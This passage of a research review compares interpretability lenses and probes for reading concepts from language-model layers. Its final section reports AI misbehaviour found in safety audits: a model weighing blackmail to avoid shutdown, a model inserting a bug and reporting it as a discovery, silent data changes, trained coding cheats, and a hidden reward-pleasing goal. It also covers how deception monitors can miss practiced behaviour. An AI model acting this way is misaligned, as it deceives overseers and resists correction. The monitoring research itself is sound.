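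The R-lens also returned far fewer junk tokens in early layers. Many of the words that replaced them were close to the current token. After "fourth" it gave "fifth", and after "color" it gave a Chinese phrase meaning "of color". On a two-step question, a Chinese phrase meaning "what is this?" appeared as early as layer 6.

### Whether this refutes the second view

The R-lens's developers concluded from its success that early layers clearly do contain something for the J-lens to find. They are right about some concepts, because a fixed matrix that gets "Italy" from an early hidden state must be using information in that state, unless it gives "Italy" for every text. But the examples are mostly words that the text names or directly suggests, and the second view is already weakest for those concepts.

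For example, a model needs to find "Japan" before it can complete "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" with "Tokyo". However, the R-lens read "Japan" from the token "sushi", whose input vector may already point partly toward "Japan" because the two words often occur together. If so, the lens would also return "Japan" for "She had sushi for lunch", where the model doesn't need to identify a country. Applying the lens directly to the input vector would show whether the first layers contributed anything.

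"Basketball" probably requires more processing, because "Jordan" is also a country and a river. If the R-lens gives "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" but not after "the river Jordan", the early layers must have combined the two parts of the name. The result for "aganst" suggests that the model had pieced together the word's spelling. Both would fit Busigin and Pinter's finding that models join pieces of words early on. Still, recognizing a name or a misspelled word is easier than working out which planet is fourth from the Sun.

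A better test case for the strong version of the second view would be a concept that no single word in the prompt suggests, read at a position after all the clues. The R-lens would have to rank the concept highly in the first third of layers, but not when one of the clues changes. For example, in "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", it would have to rank "Mars" highly at "is", and "Jupiter" instead when "fourth" is changed to "fifth".

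### Relevance and cause

Even a correct R-lens readout means something different from a J-lens readout. The J-lens estimates how a small change in the hidden state would affect the output, while the R-lens estimates how much of the output to credit to the hidden state as it is. The R-lens does not estimate the true first-order effect of a change, because it omits by design some of the ways the output would respond.

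An input's relevance also differs from the effect of removing it. Suppose a gate opens to 3 because the text asks about a country, and "sushi" supplies a value of 4 through the other branch, so their product is 12. The R-lens rule credits 6 to each branch, but removing either one would eliminate all 12. Splitting the credit also favors routes that avoid gates, so the R-lens may pass along more of the current token's input vector than the J-lens does. That would help explain readouts like "fifth" after "fourth".

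The developers tested whether the model uses the directions that the R-lens finds. They took 30 two-step questions and removed the direction v for the intermediate concept from the hidden state at the second-to-last token:

h_new = h − v ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

They did this in all layers or only in the first half, using directions from the R-lens, J-lens and logit lens in turn. The model answered each question eight times before the change and eight times after, and a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, graded the answers. In nearly every model, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing the other lenses' directions. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the change was limited to the first half of the layers.

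This answers the objection that the R-lens finds words with no role in the computation. The experiment changes the hidden state and measures the model's answers, so it does not depend on relevance being the right measure of influence. It also partly answers the objection about associations in the input vector. In the sushi question, the second-to-last token is "originated", which has no special connection with Japan. If removing "Japan" at that token prevents the model from answering, earlier attention must have brought in something related to Japan.

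The test does not establish when that happened. The first half of the layers extends well beyond the noisy first third, so all of the damage could come from the layers after that third. Repeating the experiment in only the first 10, 20 and 30 percent of layers would narrow this down.

The size of each removal could also explain some of the difference between lenses. The formula removes a vector of length |⟨h, v⟩| / ‖v‖, which depends on the angle between v and the hidden state. From a hidden state of length 100, it removes a piece of length 30 if the cosine similarity is 0.3, but 5 if the similarity is 0.05. If R-lens directions are more closely aligned with the hidden state, removing them changes it more, even if they aren't specific to the concept. A useful control would remove a piece of the same length along the R-lens direction for an unrelated country such as Brazil.

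Thirty questions are also too few to measure small differences. Eight answers to each give 240 answers per condition, but answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. At 50 percent accuracy, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if all 240 answers were independent, and about 18 if the eight answers to each question were all right or all wrong. The comparison is more precise than these figures suggest because each lens was tested on the same questions and the results agree between models. The experiment supports the claim that R-lens directions matter more than J-lens directions, but it is weaker evidence of how much more.

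### A comparison with probes

To estimate how early any lens could succeed, the developers trained linear probes to tell apart ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten famous athletes. They recorded the first layer where a probe reached at least 99 percent accuracy and compared it with the layer where each lens first found the answer to a simple factual question. The R-lens consistently found the answer at an earlier layer than the J-lens, closer to the layer where the probes succeeded.

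A probe can distinguish Michael Jordan from nine other athletes by their names, even if the hidden state contains nothing about basketball, so its success doesn't show that a lens should be able to find the sport at that layer. A lens can also succeed at an earlier layer than a probe, as the R-lens did for landmarks. A probe has to separate all ten concepts almost perfectly, while a lens can find one concept before the others are equally clear. The developers call the comparison crude and do not rely on it heavily.

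When the developers compared the layers of Qwen3.6-27B by the relations among their token directions, the layers formed four or five blocks with the J-lens and two or three with the R-lens. The boundaries in such plots, probably including the one for Sonnet 4.5, therefore depend partly on how the backward pass works.

They also measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to each lens's directions. The responses to R-lens and J-lens directions were similar throughout the model, and in the later workspace layers both clearly exceeded the response to a typical neuron's direction. If early layers already used R-lens directions as a common format for concepts, one would expect the MLP blocks there to respond more strongly to them than to J-lens directions. The result is closer to the weak version of the second view, in which early layers hold information about concepts but don't yet use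 it in a general way.

### Bad derivatives or bad positions

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, later used the R-lens's backward pass in the J++-lens, which recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens in their tests. They also identified another source of noise. Some token positions produce very noisy gradients, and the J-lens weights all positions equally. In practice, the cluster weights in the J++-lens mostly discard clusters that produce poor readouts.

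The improvement suggests that the backward-pass rules left some important errors, because discarding positions should otherwise have helped very little. But the J++-lens also has other advantages. It is fitted on labeled examples, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey filter out spurious tokens after computing the readout, which makes the token list look cleaner without improving the matrix that produces it.

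A comparison that adds one change at a time would separate these effects, especially if it reported early layers separately and used questions that weren't used to fit any of the lenses. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) points to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for this kind of lens that could provide a common set of tasks. GPT-2 Large would also be a good model for testing the R-lens, because relevance predicted the effects of patching its MLP outputs far better than gradients did, and the J-lens performed poorly on the two smaller GPT-2 models in the replication. If an R-lens still performed worse than the logit lens there, faulty derivatives would be a less likely explanation for the J-lens's failure on GPT-2.

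## Where the views disagree and what the evidence decides

The R-lens can decode "Italy" from an early hidden state with a fixed matrix, but the text in that example contained "Verona". For concepts that are less obvious from the input, the four views differ on whether the hidden state contains the concept, whether the model uses it at that depth, and whether a fixed linear map can decode it. Most of the evidence on these points comes from experiments without lenses.

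### Whether the concept is present

At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A probe can answer many questions from that alone. If the current token is "Merkel", a probe can learn to answer "politician" from the input vector, before the model has computed anything. The useful measure is therefore how much better a probe does at a given layer than on the input vectors.

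*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a probe can recover the current token at each depth of several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The probe multiplies the hidden state by a trained matrix, adds a trained vector and compares the result with the model's input vectors, so it is a kind of tuned lens for the input instead of the output. It worked best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered. Early layers therefore do allow stable linear decoding, but into the current token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found that word identity is easiest to decode in early layers, while inflection stays decodable throughout.

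Ambiguous names are a better test of whether early layers add anything. "Georgia" has the same input vector whether it refers to the country or the US state, so only context can separate the two. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well hidden states group mentions by the person, place or team they refer to. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama-2 7B's score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. For different names of the same thing, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", it rose from 0.30 to 0.81. Static word vectors, which ignore context, did much worse than the best layers. Across models, a linear probe reached an F1 score of about 0.9, and performance peaked about 20 percent of the way through the layers.

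The true depth in ordinary reading may be greater. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and used the second mention, so the hidden state could draw on words that normally come after the name. They also used the entity labels to choose the 20 dimensions in which they compared hidden states. This was reasonable, because even random vectors score well in thousands of dimensions but almost zero in 20. However, the result shows what a labeled linear map can find, not what a general-purpose lens would find.

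Some abstract properties also appear early. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trained probes to classify sentences by their construction, the abstract pattern that links a verb to its subject and objects. At layer 1 of 12, the probes scored at or near chance (25 percent). At layer 2, they scored above 90 percent, even when they used only the hidden state at a word like "the", which doesn't itself identify the construction. But BERT processes text in both directions, so every position can use the whole sentence from the first layer, which is impossible in a left-to-right model.

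The meaning of a whole sentence takes more layers to form. Rizwan and colleagues compared sentences with a paraphrase in different words and with a near copy that meant something else. In ordinary language models, the original sentence's hidden states were often closer to those of the near copy, and only the later layers separated the two more reliably. Performance on several other meaning-based tasks improved from early to middle layers, dipped, and recovered near the top. The dip fell at roughly 40 to 60 percent of depth, where J-lens readouts in Sonnet 4.5 are coherent. These are different models, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a clear lens readout as a measure of how much meaning a layer holds.

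These results rule out the claim that early layers only copy their input. By about a fifth of the way through their layers, several models represent which Georgia a text refers to. But the entity probes tested for things the text names, and neither they nor the sentence tests covered a concept like "Mars" that a model has to infer from a description.

### Whether the model uses it at that depth

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing studies have produced "a rich catalogue of information" found in activations. To find out which of this information affects the model's answer, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the answer.

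Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how early a model can stop processing a name and still recall a fact about it. For prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the hidden states at the name's tokens after some layer and copied them over the states at those tokens in every later layer. This stops the model from processing the name any further, although later words can still attend to it. They then looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get "German". Over 2,000 prompts per model, the average was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers.

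| Event | Model | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Name needs no further processing | Llama 3.1 8B | 14% on average |
| Entities are easiest to tell apart | Llama-2 7B | About 20% |
| Name needs no further processing | Qwen3 8B | 22% on average |
| "Paris" appears in the J-lens for the Eiffel Tower prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | 29 to 36% |
| J-lens readouts become coherent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 38% |
| Logit lens stops returning noise | Qwen2.5-7B | About 79% |

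So if these models are comparable, the model has usually finished processing a name before lens readouts become clear. This weakens the argument that factual knowledge enters the residual stream only in the middle layers, which was the best support for the view that early layers hold no word-like concepts.

Other interventions also suggest that early layers matter for factual recall. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) studied vision-language models that recall facts less well than the language models they were built from. Copying MLP activations from the original language model restored the most performance when the activations came from early layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early MLP layers sharply reduced factual recall in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models, blocking early attention had this effect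 instead.

A fact seems to enter over several layers rather than at any single one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing restores part of a disrupted computation to see how much of the right answer returns. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together gave a recovery score of 0.781, though no single MLP layer contributed more than about 0.03. Adding the attention output of layer 0 raised the score to 0.943. Hochman and colleagues likewise found that the name had to pass through several layers, often with gaps between them.

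Hochman and colleagues conclude that the attribute is fully available once the name needs no more processing. But a state that merely identifies Angela Merkel could pass the same test if later layers look up her language at the word "is", so these experiments do not show that the early hidden state at "Merkel" contains "German". In about 15 percent of cases, processing at later words had to use the correct name as early as layer 0. This surprised Hochman and colleagues because the model should not have computed the attribute by then. For those facts, at least some of the lookup probably happens outside the name's position.

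The answer may also depend on more than one state. When Hochman and colleagues supplied the finished state to all later layers but used another person's states in the earlier ones, Llama gave the right answer in only 56 percent of cases and Qwen in only 44 percent. In the other cases, processing the later words also depended on the name's earlier states. A lens that reads one layer at a time would capture only part of what the model uses.

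Removing a concept from early layers can also make it seem less important there than it is. For about four-fifths of the facts, Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that could do the same job, ending on average at 44 percent of depth in Llama and 50 percent in Qwen. They don't know whether the model ever uses these backup layers without intervention. If it does, an ablation limited to the first third of the layers could leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally relies on them.

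Position also matters. Huang and Wang describe an experiment on questions that require a model to go from a city to its state or country and then to the capital. The state or country was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it for a different one changed the answer more often at the city's name. For a question like the one about Mars, a clear readout at the last word might therefore be a less important copy of something the model computed earlier in the text.

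### Whether a fixed linear map can reach it

The named-entity probes show that a linear map can find content in early layers when researchers train it with labels, but they usually train a lens without labels.

The best early-layer result for a lens comes from GLM-5.2, the language model that Lee and colleagues connected to a vision encoder. Besides the test with dogs and grass, they ran a stricter one with cats. On six images of dogs and six of cats, they measured how often the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on dog patches, then subtracted how often it did so on cat patches. A lens that always ranked "dog" higher would score zero. The J-lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50 of 78. Like the test with grass, this supports the view that early layers use different coordinates, but only for content that the vision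 encoder supplied. The smaller Qwen models again showed no comparable effect.

Changing the backward pass does not always help. *U-Space* (2026) used the J-lens to detect when language models are uncertain, and replacing it with the R-lens did not improve detection in the early layers. Either those layers do not yet represent uncertainty, or the lenses missed it for some reason other than the errors that the R-lens corrects.

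If no fixed map works, a nonlinear reader might. Researchers have tried three main kinds, all of which use a language model to interpret the hidden state:

- Patchscopes inserts the hidden state into a different prompt, such as a list of names with descriptions, and lets the model continue the text.
- An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about inserted hidden states.
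- A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, trains one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description.

A readout method like this can return whole phrases. The usual lenses rank single tokens, so they poorly suit a name like "Angela Merkel". For this reason, *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) extends the logit lens to decode whole names.

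Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to try to recover the full name from the hidden state at each layer that the fact depended on. This worked in only 12.9 percent of cases in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen, although the model could still use these states to produce the right attribute. So a nonlinear decoder can also miss information that the model uses. Hochman and colleagues suggest that a model can retrieve a fact without first forming an explicit representation of the name. Alternatively, the hidden state may not work well in the prompt that Patchscopes inserts it into.

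*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a reader on six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33. The reader learned something from every layer, but it did best at layer 27 and less well on early layers. A reader can describe a text fairly well just by recovering its words, which is easiest in early layers, so success at layer 3 does not show that the layer contains anything more abstract than the words.

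Secret words are a fairer test because the input doesn't have to reveal anything about the answer. Researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word such as "moon" without naming it, then test whether a reader can find the word from the model's hidden states. The input may be as short as "Hint me". Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran this test at every layer of four models in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*.

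| Model | Depths at which the oracle could read the word | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 24 to 50% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 to 89% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50 to 95%, after a gradual rise from 18% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58 to 91%, and at chance before 44% | 38% |

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, a concept that appears nowhere in the text can be read less than a third of the way through the layers. That counts against the strongest version of the second view, in which early layers hold only what the input gives them. The evidence is limited, though, because fine-tuning trained the word into the model. An early layer could add "moon" to every conversation without inferring it from the text, whereas getting to "Mars" requires combining several clues.

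The result for Qwen3.6-27B is harder to interpret. Its oracle had trained on hidden states from 25 percent of depth, so its training included early layers. But fine-tuning had changed every layer of the secret-keeping model, and nobody knows which layer first added the word. The oracle may have failed before 44 percent of depth because the hidden states did not yet contain the word.

Failure to name the word in free text is also weak evidence that the word is absent. In all four models, nearly every wrong answer named none of the 20 possible words. When Torrielli and colleagues made the oracle choose from the list, it got 32 to 48 percent of these cases right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a related problem where fine-tuning leaves an oracle unable to report a particular concept even when the hidden state contains it.

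### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced NLAs at Anthropic in May. Both parts start as copies of the model under study. For a hidden state h, the first part writes a description z and the second produces a reconstruction ĥ from z alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

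FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA does not need linear structure, so it could in principle read content that every lens misses. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on middle to late layers, usually two-thirds of the way through the model. One model had a hidden goal of pleasing the reward model that scored it in training. An NLA trained just before the midpoint described that goal. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through did not, although it often mentioned particular habits that the goal produced. Some content is therefore easier to read before the later layers.

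Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closest to testing early layers directly. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and gave it hidden states from other layers. For six of 20 secret words, the NLA found the word more reliably in an early layer than in layer 24. They also added a vector for a chosen concept to the hidden states at layer 12, a third of the way through the model. The NLA named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

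This suggests that a nonlinear reader can still work despite a change of coordinates between layers 12 and 24, since this one was trained only on layer 24. But Bazzani and Mossing added the vector at every position, at various strengths scaled to the length of a typical hidden state, so it may have been easier to detect than most natural content. They also chose layer 12 because steering worked best there, and they didn't compare the NLA with a lens. The experiment therefore shows that a reader can detect an added concept at the edge of the noisy region, but it doesn't show that a reader can detect a natural one at 10 or 20 percent of depth.

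### When the reader supplies the answer

Success with a nonlinear reader is harder to interpret than success with a matrix. Suppose an early hidden state encodes only that the last two words are "Eiffel Tower". An NLA could still write "a landmark in Paris, France", because it is a language model that has learned where the tower is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inference the most worrying problem with their method, since a description can include information the hidden state does not contain.

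The risk is probably greatest in early layers, because they encode word identity more clearly than anything else and language models are very good at drawing conclusions from words. Training does little to prevent it because the part that rebuilds the hidden state is also a copy of the model. If the description quotes the text, this part can recompute much of the state from the quotation.

Bazzani and Mossing measured how well quoting the text works at layer 24. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that took hidden states from those 12 positions reached about 0.8. An early state depends even more on the current token and its neighbors, so quotation should work even better there. A high FVE at an early layer would therefore be weak evidence that the description names anything the model has worked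 out.

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighboring tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA and an activation oracle read the same hidden states, but their answers shared only a minority of concepts, so at least one of them must have left out or added a good deal.

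Secret words avoid most of this problem, because the reader can't use general knowledge to guess "moon" from "Hint me". For ordinary text, the simplest control is to give the reader only the input vectors. If it writes "Paris" from the input vectors of "Eiffel Tower", then getting "Paris" from layer 5 isn't evidence that the earlier layers retrieved it.

### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view predicts for readouts in the first third of a model. "Readable" means the lens would name relevant concepts, including inferred ones.

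| Test | Different coordinates | No word-like concepts yet | No fixed map is enough | Errors in the backward pass | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fitting data | Helps only if the map was undertrained | Still noisy | Still noisy | Still noisy | Partly |
| A better affine map | Readable | Still noisy | Still noisy | Readable | Partly |
| Changed gradient rules | No clear prediction | Still noisy | Little change | Readable | Yes, but mostly for concepts the text suggests |
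| A nonlinear reader | No better than the best affine map | Finds only input words and its own guesses | Much better than any fixed map | No better than the best affine map | Partly, without a direct comparison with lenses |

In one small reproduction of the J-lens, more data made the early readouts cleaner, but nobody has reported whether two early lenses fitted on different texts agree. The tuned lens only partly tests whether a better affine map would work, because it learns only what helps predict the next token. A fairer test would train one affine map to name thousands of labeled concepts, then try it on concepts left out of training. If the map succeeded 20 percent of the way through the model, the claim that no fixed map is enough would be wrong for those concepts.

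The views conflict less than they appear to in the table, because they partly explain different failures. At the same layer, the logit lens can fail because the coordinates differ, and the J-lens can fail because of errors in its derivatives. In that case, a good fixed matrix exists, but neither method finds it. The view that no fixed map is enough is also compatible with the weak version of the second view, because early layers could encode France differently in each kind of text.

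The explanations conflict only when they concern the same concept at the same layer and position. If "Mars" is absent there, a faulty backward pass cannot be hiding it. Similarly, it cannot be true that no fixed map can read "Mars" if better derivatives would produce one that does. But different explanations can be right for different concepts, so an average over many prompts can obscure which explanation is right for each concept.

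### A planted concept

To settle it, researchers would need a concept that they know is present from a certain layer onward and that the input words do not reveal. They could create one by teaching a model a code:

| | "one" | "two" |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | France | Japan |
| "blue" | Japan | France |

Neither word of a pair identifies the country on its own, because "red" goes with France half of the time, and so does "one". The researchers would freeze all but one layer of the model, then train that layer until the model completes "Red one. The capital is" with "Paris". Below the trained layer, the hidden states are identical to the original model's. If a reader decodes France from those states, the result is either a guess or based on something unrelated, so counting these results directly measures false alarms.

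The trained layer might learn to produce "Paris" without representing France. Researchers could check this by training the layer only on capitals and then testing the model on languages and currencies. If the model also gets "French" and "euro" right, the layer has probably added something that later layers use as a representation of France.

They would repeat this with dozens of codes and with the trained layer at 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of depth. The 50 percent layer is a control, because the usual lenses should work there. At each depth they would apply the logit lens, tuned lens, J-lens and R-lens, along with a linear probe, Patchscopes and an NLA. They would also run each method on the input vectors alone as a baseline. With only four combinations of words, the probe could learn the code from its labels, so it also needs a baseline on the original model, which never learned the code.

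Ablation would show whether the model uses what the readers find. Restoring the original version of the trained layer removes the concept completely, so the model should no longer give the answer. The researchers could then remove only the component along the direction that each lens assigns to France and, as a separate control, remove a component of the same length along the direction for Brazil. Backup routes would be less of a problem than with natural facts because no other layer has learned the code.

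If the tuned lens or the probe decoded France at 20 percent of depth and the logit lens didn't, the likely reason would be that the early layers use different coordinates from the output space. If the R-lens decoded it and the J-lens didn't, the problem would be in the backward pass. If only the nonlinear decoders succeeded, that would support the view that no fixed map is enough to decode early layers.

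One weakness is that training might make the layer write "France" in whatever form the later layers can most easily use, and that form could also be unusually easy to read. The researchers could check how closely the planted state resembles the state at the same layer when a text names France. They could also take a vector from such texts and add it at several strengths, much as Bazzani and Mossing did.

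Planting France cannot show whether a model has worked out "Mars" at 20 percent of depth. It can show how much to trust a reader that fails to find it. Let p be how often a reader finds planted concepts at some layer, f how often it raises a false alarm, and n how often it finds the right concept in natural questions. If natural concepts are as easy to read as planted ones, the share of questions in which the concept is present is

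(n − f) / (p − f)

With p = 0.90, f = 0.05 and n = 0.22, the share would be 0.20. If n were 0.05 instead, the share would be zero, and the best explanation would be that the model has not yet computed the concept. But if p were also close to 0.05, the reader could not detect even a concept known to be there, so its failure to find "Mars" would not be evidence that the concept was absent.

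## What this means for detecting goals or deception early in the forward pass

A test with planted concepts would show how often a decoder misses a concept that is present. Safety auditors could use that miss rate when they check whether a model's hidden states reveal a goal or a lie that its text conceals. How much the early noise hinders them depends on what "early" means.

### Early in depth and early in the text

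A model runs all its layers on the prompt before it writes the first word of an answer. An auditor can therefore read the prompt's tokens at a late layer, such as one at 60 percent of depth, before the answer begins.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which a user reports taking Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is normal, or 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose. At the word "is", 58 percent of the way through the layers, the J-lens gave "safe" and "safely" for the normal dose but "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the overdose. The model had not yet reached the user's question. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the lens gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

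In another seven prompts, the user asked the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet. The item the model later named was already at or near the top of the J-lens list while the model was processing the request.

A lens can give a warning before the model answers, even if it can't read the first third of the layers. Reading those layers would save only the time the remaining layers take to process the same tokens, and a monitor that blocks answers or tool calls can usually wait that long. A better reason to care about early layers is that a goal might be readable, or might influence the model, only there.

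### What audits found in the workspace layers

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model had written anything, "leverage" and "scandal" appeared in the readouts for the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared in the readouts for the shutdown announcement. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the readouts near the beginning of the prompt.

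To find out whether this apparent recognition of a test affected the model's behavior, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word pieces, such as "fictional", "benchmark" and "mock", from the workspace layers at every position. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without this ablation. With it, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the ablated runs the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

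An outside reviewer pointed out that removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write that word, so the fall from 71 to 3 percent could happen even if the model still recognized the test. The rise in blackmail could have the same cause, because the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and reasoning that never mentions a test may lead to a different decision. One could check this by blocking the 28 tokens from the output without changing any hidden states and seeing whether blackmail rises as much. The 180 runs also come from only six prompts, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would.

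Several other cases come from the safety audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, a tool returned a wrong number and the model silently replaced it with the right one. "Hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool had returned anything, so the word could not refer to the replacement. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Even a clear readout from the middle layers can therefore be easy to misread.

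Gurnee and colleagues compared a normal model with one trained to cheat on coding tasks. The trained model had first read synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they made each answer begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the J-lens's top ten tokens at that position. These words appeared often in the trained model and almost never in the normal one. They were already common after the model had read the documents but before it had practiced cheating, so they may partly reflect the subject of its training. On prompts that did not involve coding, the lens detected nothing.

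Another model had learned to write answers that would score highly with the reward models used in training, and to hide this from users. It believed, for example, that they gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readouts even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the baseline's J-lens readouts or in the trained model's logit lens readouts.

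### Deliberate reasoning usually reaches readable layers

If a model has to work something out in steps, it can't complete the later steps in the first few layers. For example, Opus 4.5 solved "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out any steps. The J-lens showed none of the intermediate results in the first third of the layers. The sum, 21, reached the top of the list at about 71 percent of depth, 42 at about 79 percent, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers. Blackmail also takes several steps, because the model has to connect the affair with the shutdown and see that it could use the affair to prevent the shutdown. An auditor would expect to find most of that reasoning in the middle layers.

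For this kind of reasoning, the directions that the J-lens reads matter more than the rest of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues took 90 questions with an unstated intermediate concept and found a direction for each concept without using the lens. They split each direction into a part made from J-lens directions and a remainder, which held most of the variance. Swapping the J-lens part for that of another concept changed the model's answer to match in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, but in only 6 percent when they also kept the swap from affecting activity along the J-lens directions. In these questions, information outside the J-lens directions influenced the answer mostly by first changing the activity along them.

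A larger ablation supports the same conclusion. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Math performance fell much less when the model could write out its work, probably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results in its hidden states. An auditor could then read those steps in the text.

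Withholding information may also depend on readable layers. In one experiment, a sentence implied a concept such as France without naming it, and the model had to name either France or a different country. Removing the "France" direction between 38 and 54 percent of depth hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to avoid France. Avoiding a word on request is much simpler than hiding a goal, though both require the model to represent something without saying it.

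*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that most concepts the R-lens finds early also appear in later J-lens readouts. An auditor who starts at 38 percent of depth therefore misses some of the earlier computation but can usually still find the concept.

### Practiced behavior may never appear

The same ablation had little effect on many other tasks. Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences are grammatical and finding answers in a passage. In the experiment with Spanish text, Gurnee and colleagues also inserted a French sentence and asked whether the language had changed. The model answered "Yes" even after they had swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French", so it was using information about the language that the swap did not change.

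Gurnee and colleagues call such tasks automatic and warn that a misaligned behavior could become automatic too if training rewarded it often enough. For example, a model that has learned to flatter users may not need to represent "flattery" or make a plan each time, so they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. A plan can also go unnoticed if its main concept has no single-token name.

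This serious gap extends beyond the early layers, because automatic processing can take place at any depth, including the layers where the J-lens works best. A lens that read the first third of the layers perfectly could still miss a habit that never activates a word-like direction. Practiced behavior can also remain visible in the readout. The model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks had practiced through reinforcement learning, which made deception-related words more common.

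Some concepts appear only in early readouts, such as "Italy" at the word "Verona" with the R-lens. The known examples are facts that the text suggests, not goals. Nobody has yet shown a model that represents a goal or a decision to deceive only in the first third of its layers, but the possibility can't be ruled out, partly because the tools for finding such a case work poorly at those depths.

### Labeled probes at different depths

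Probes trained on labeled examples may work at depths where lenses fail. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained an influential probe for strategic deception. They instructed a model to respond honestly or dishonestly to simple facts, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, so they may be detecting invention in general.

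Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes at 20 and 66 percent of depth in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They expected the deeper layer to do better, partly because Boxo and colleagues had found detection close to chance in early layers, best in the middle and slightly worse toward the end. Liars' Bench, the other benchmark they built on, uses the 20 percent layer as standard.

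The table shows two of their seven probes. The transferred probe is a linear classifier trained on other examples of lying. The within-set probe is trained on half of each test set and evaluated on the other half. Results are given as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the model lies about | Transferred probe, 20% | Transferred probe, 66% | Within-set probe, 20% | Within-set probe, 66% |
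|---|---|---|---|---|
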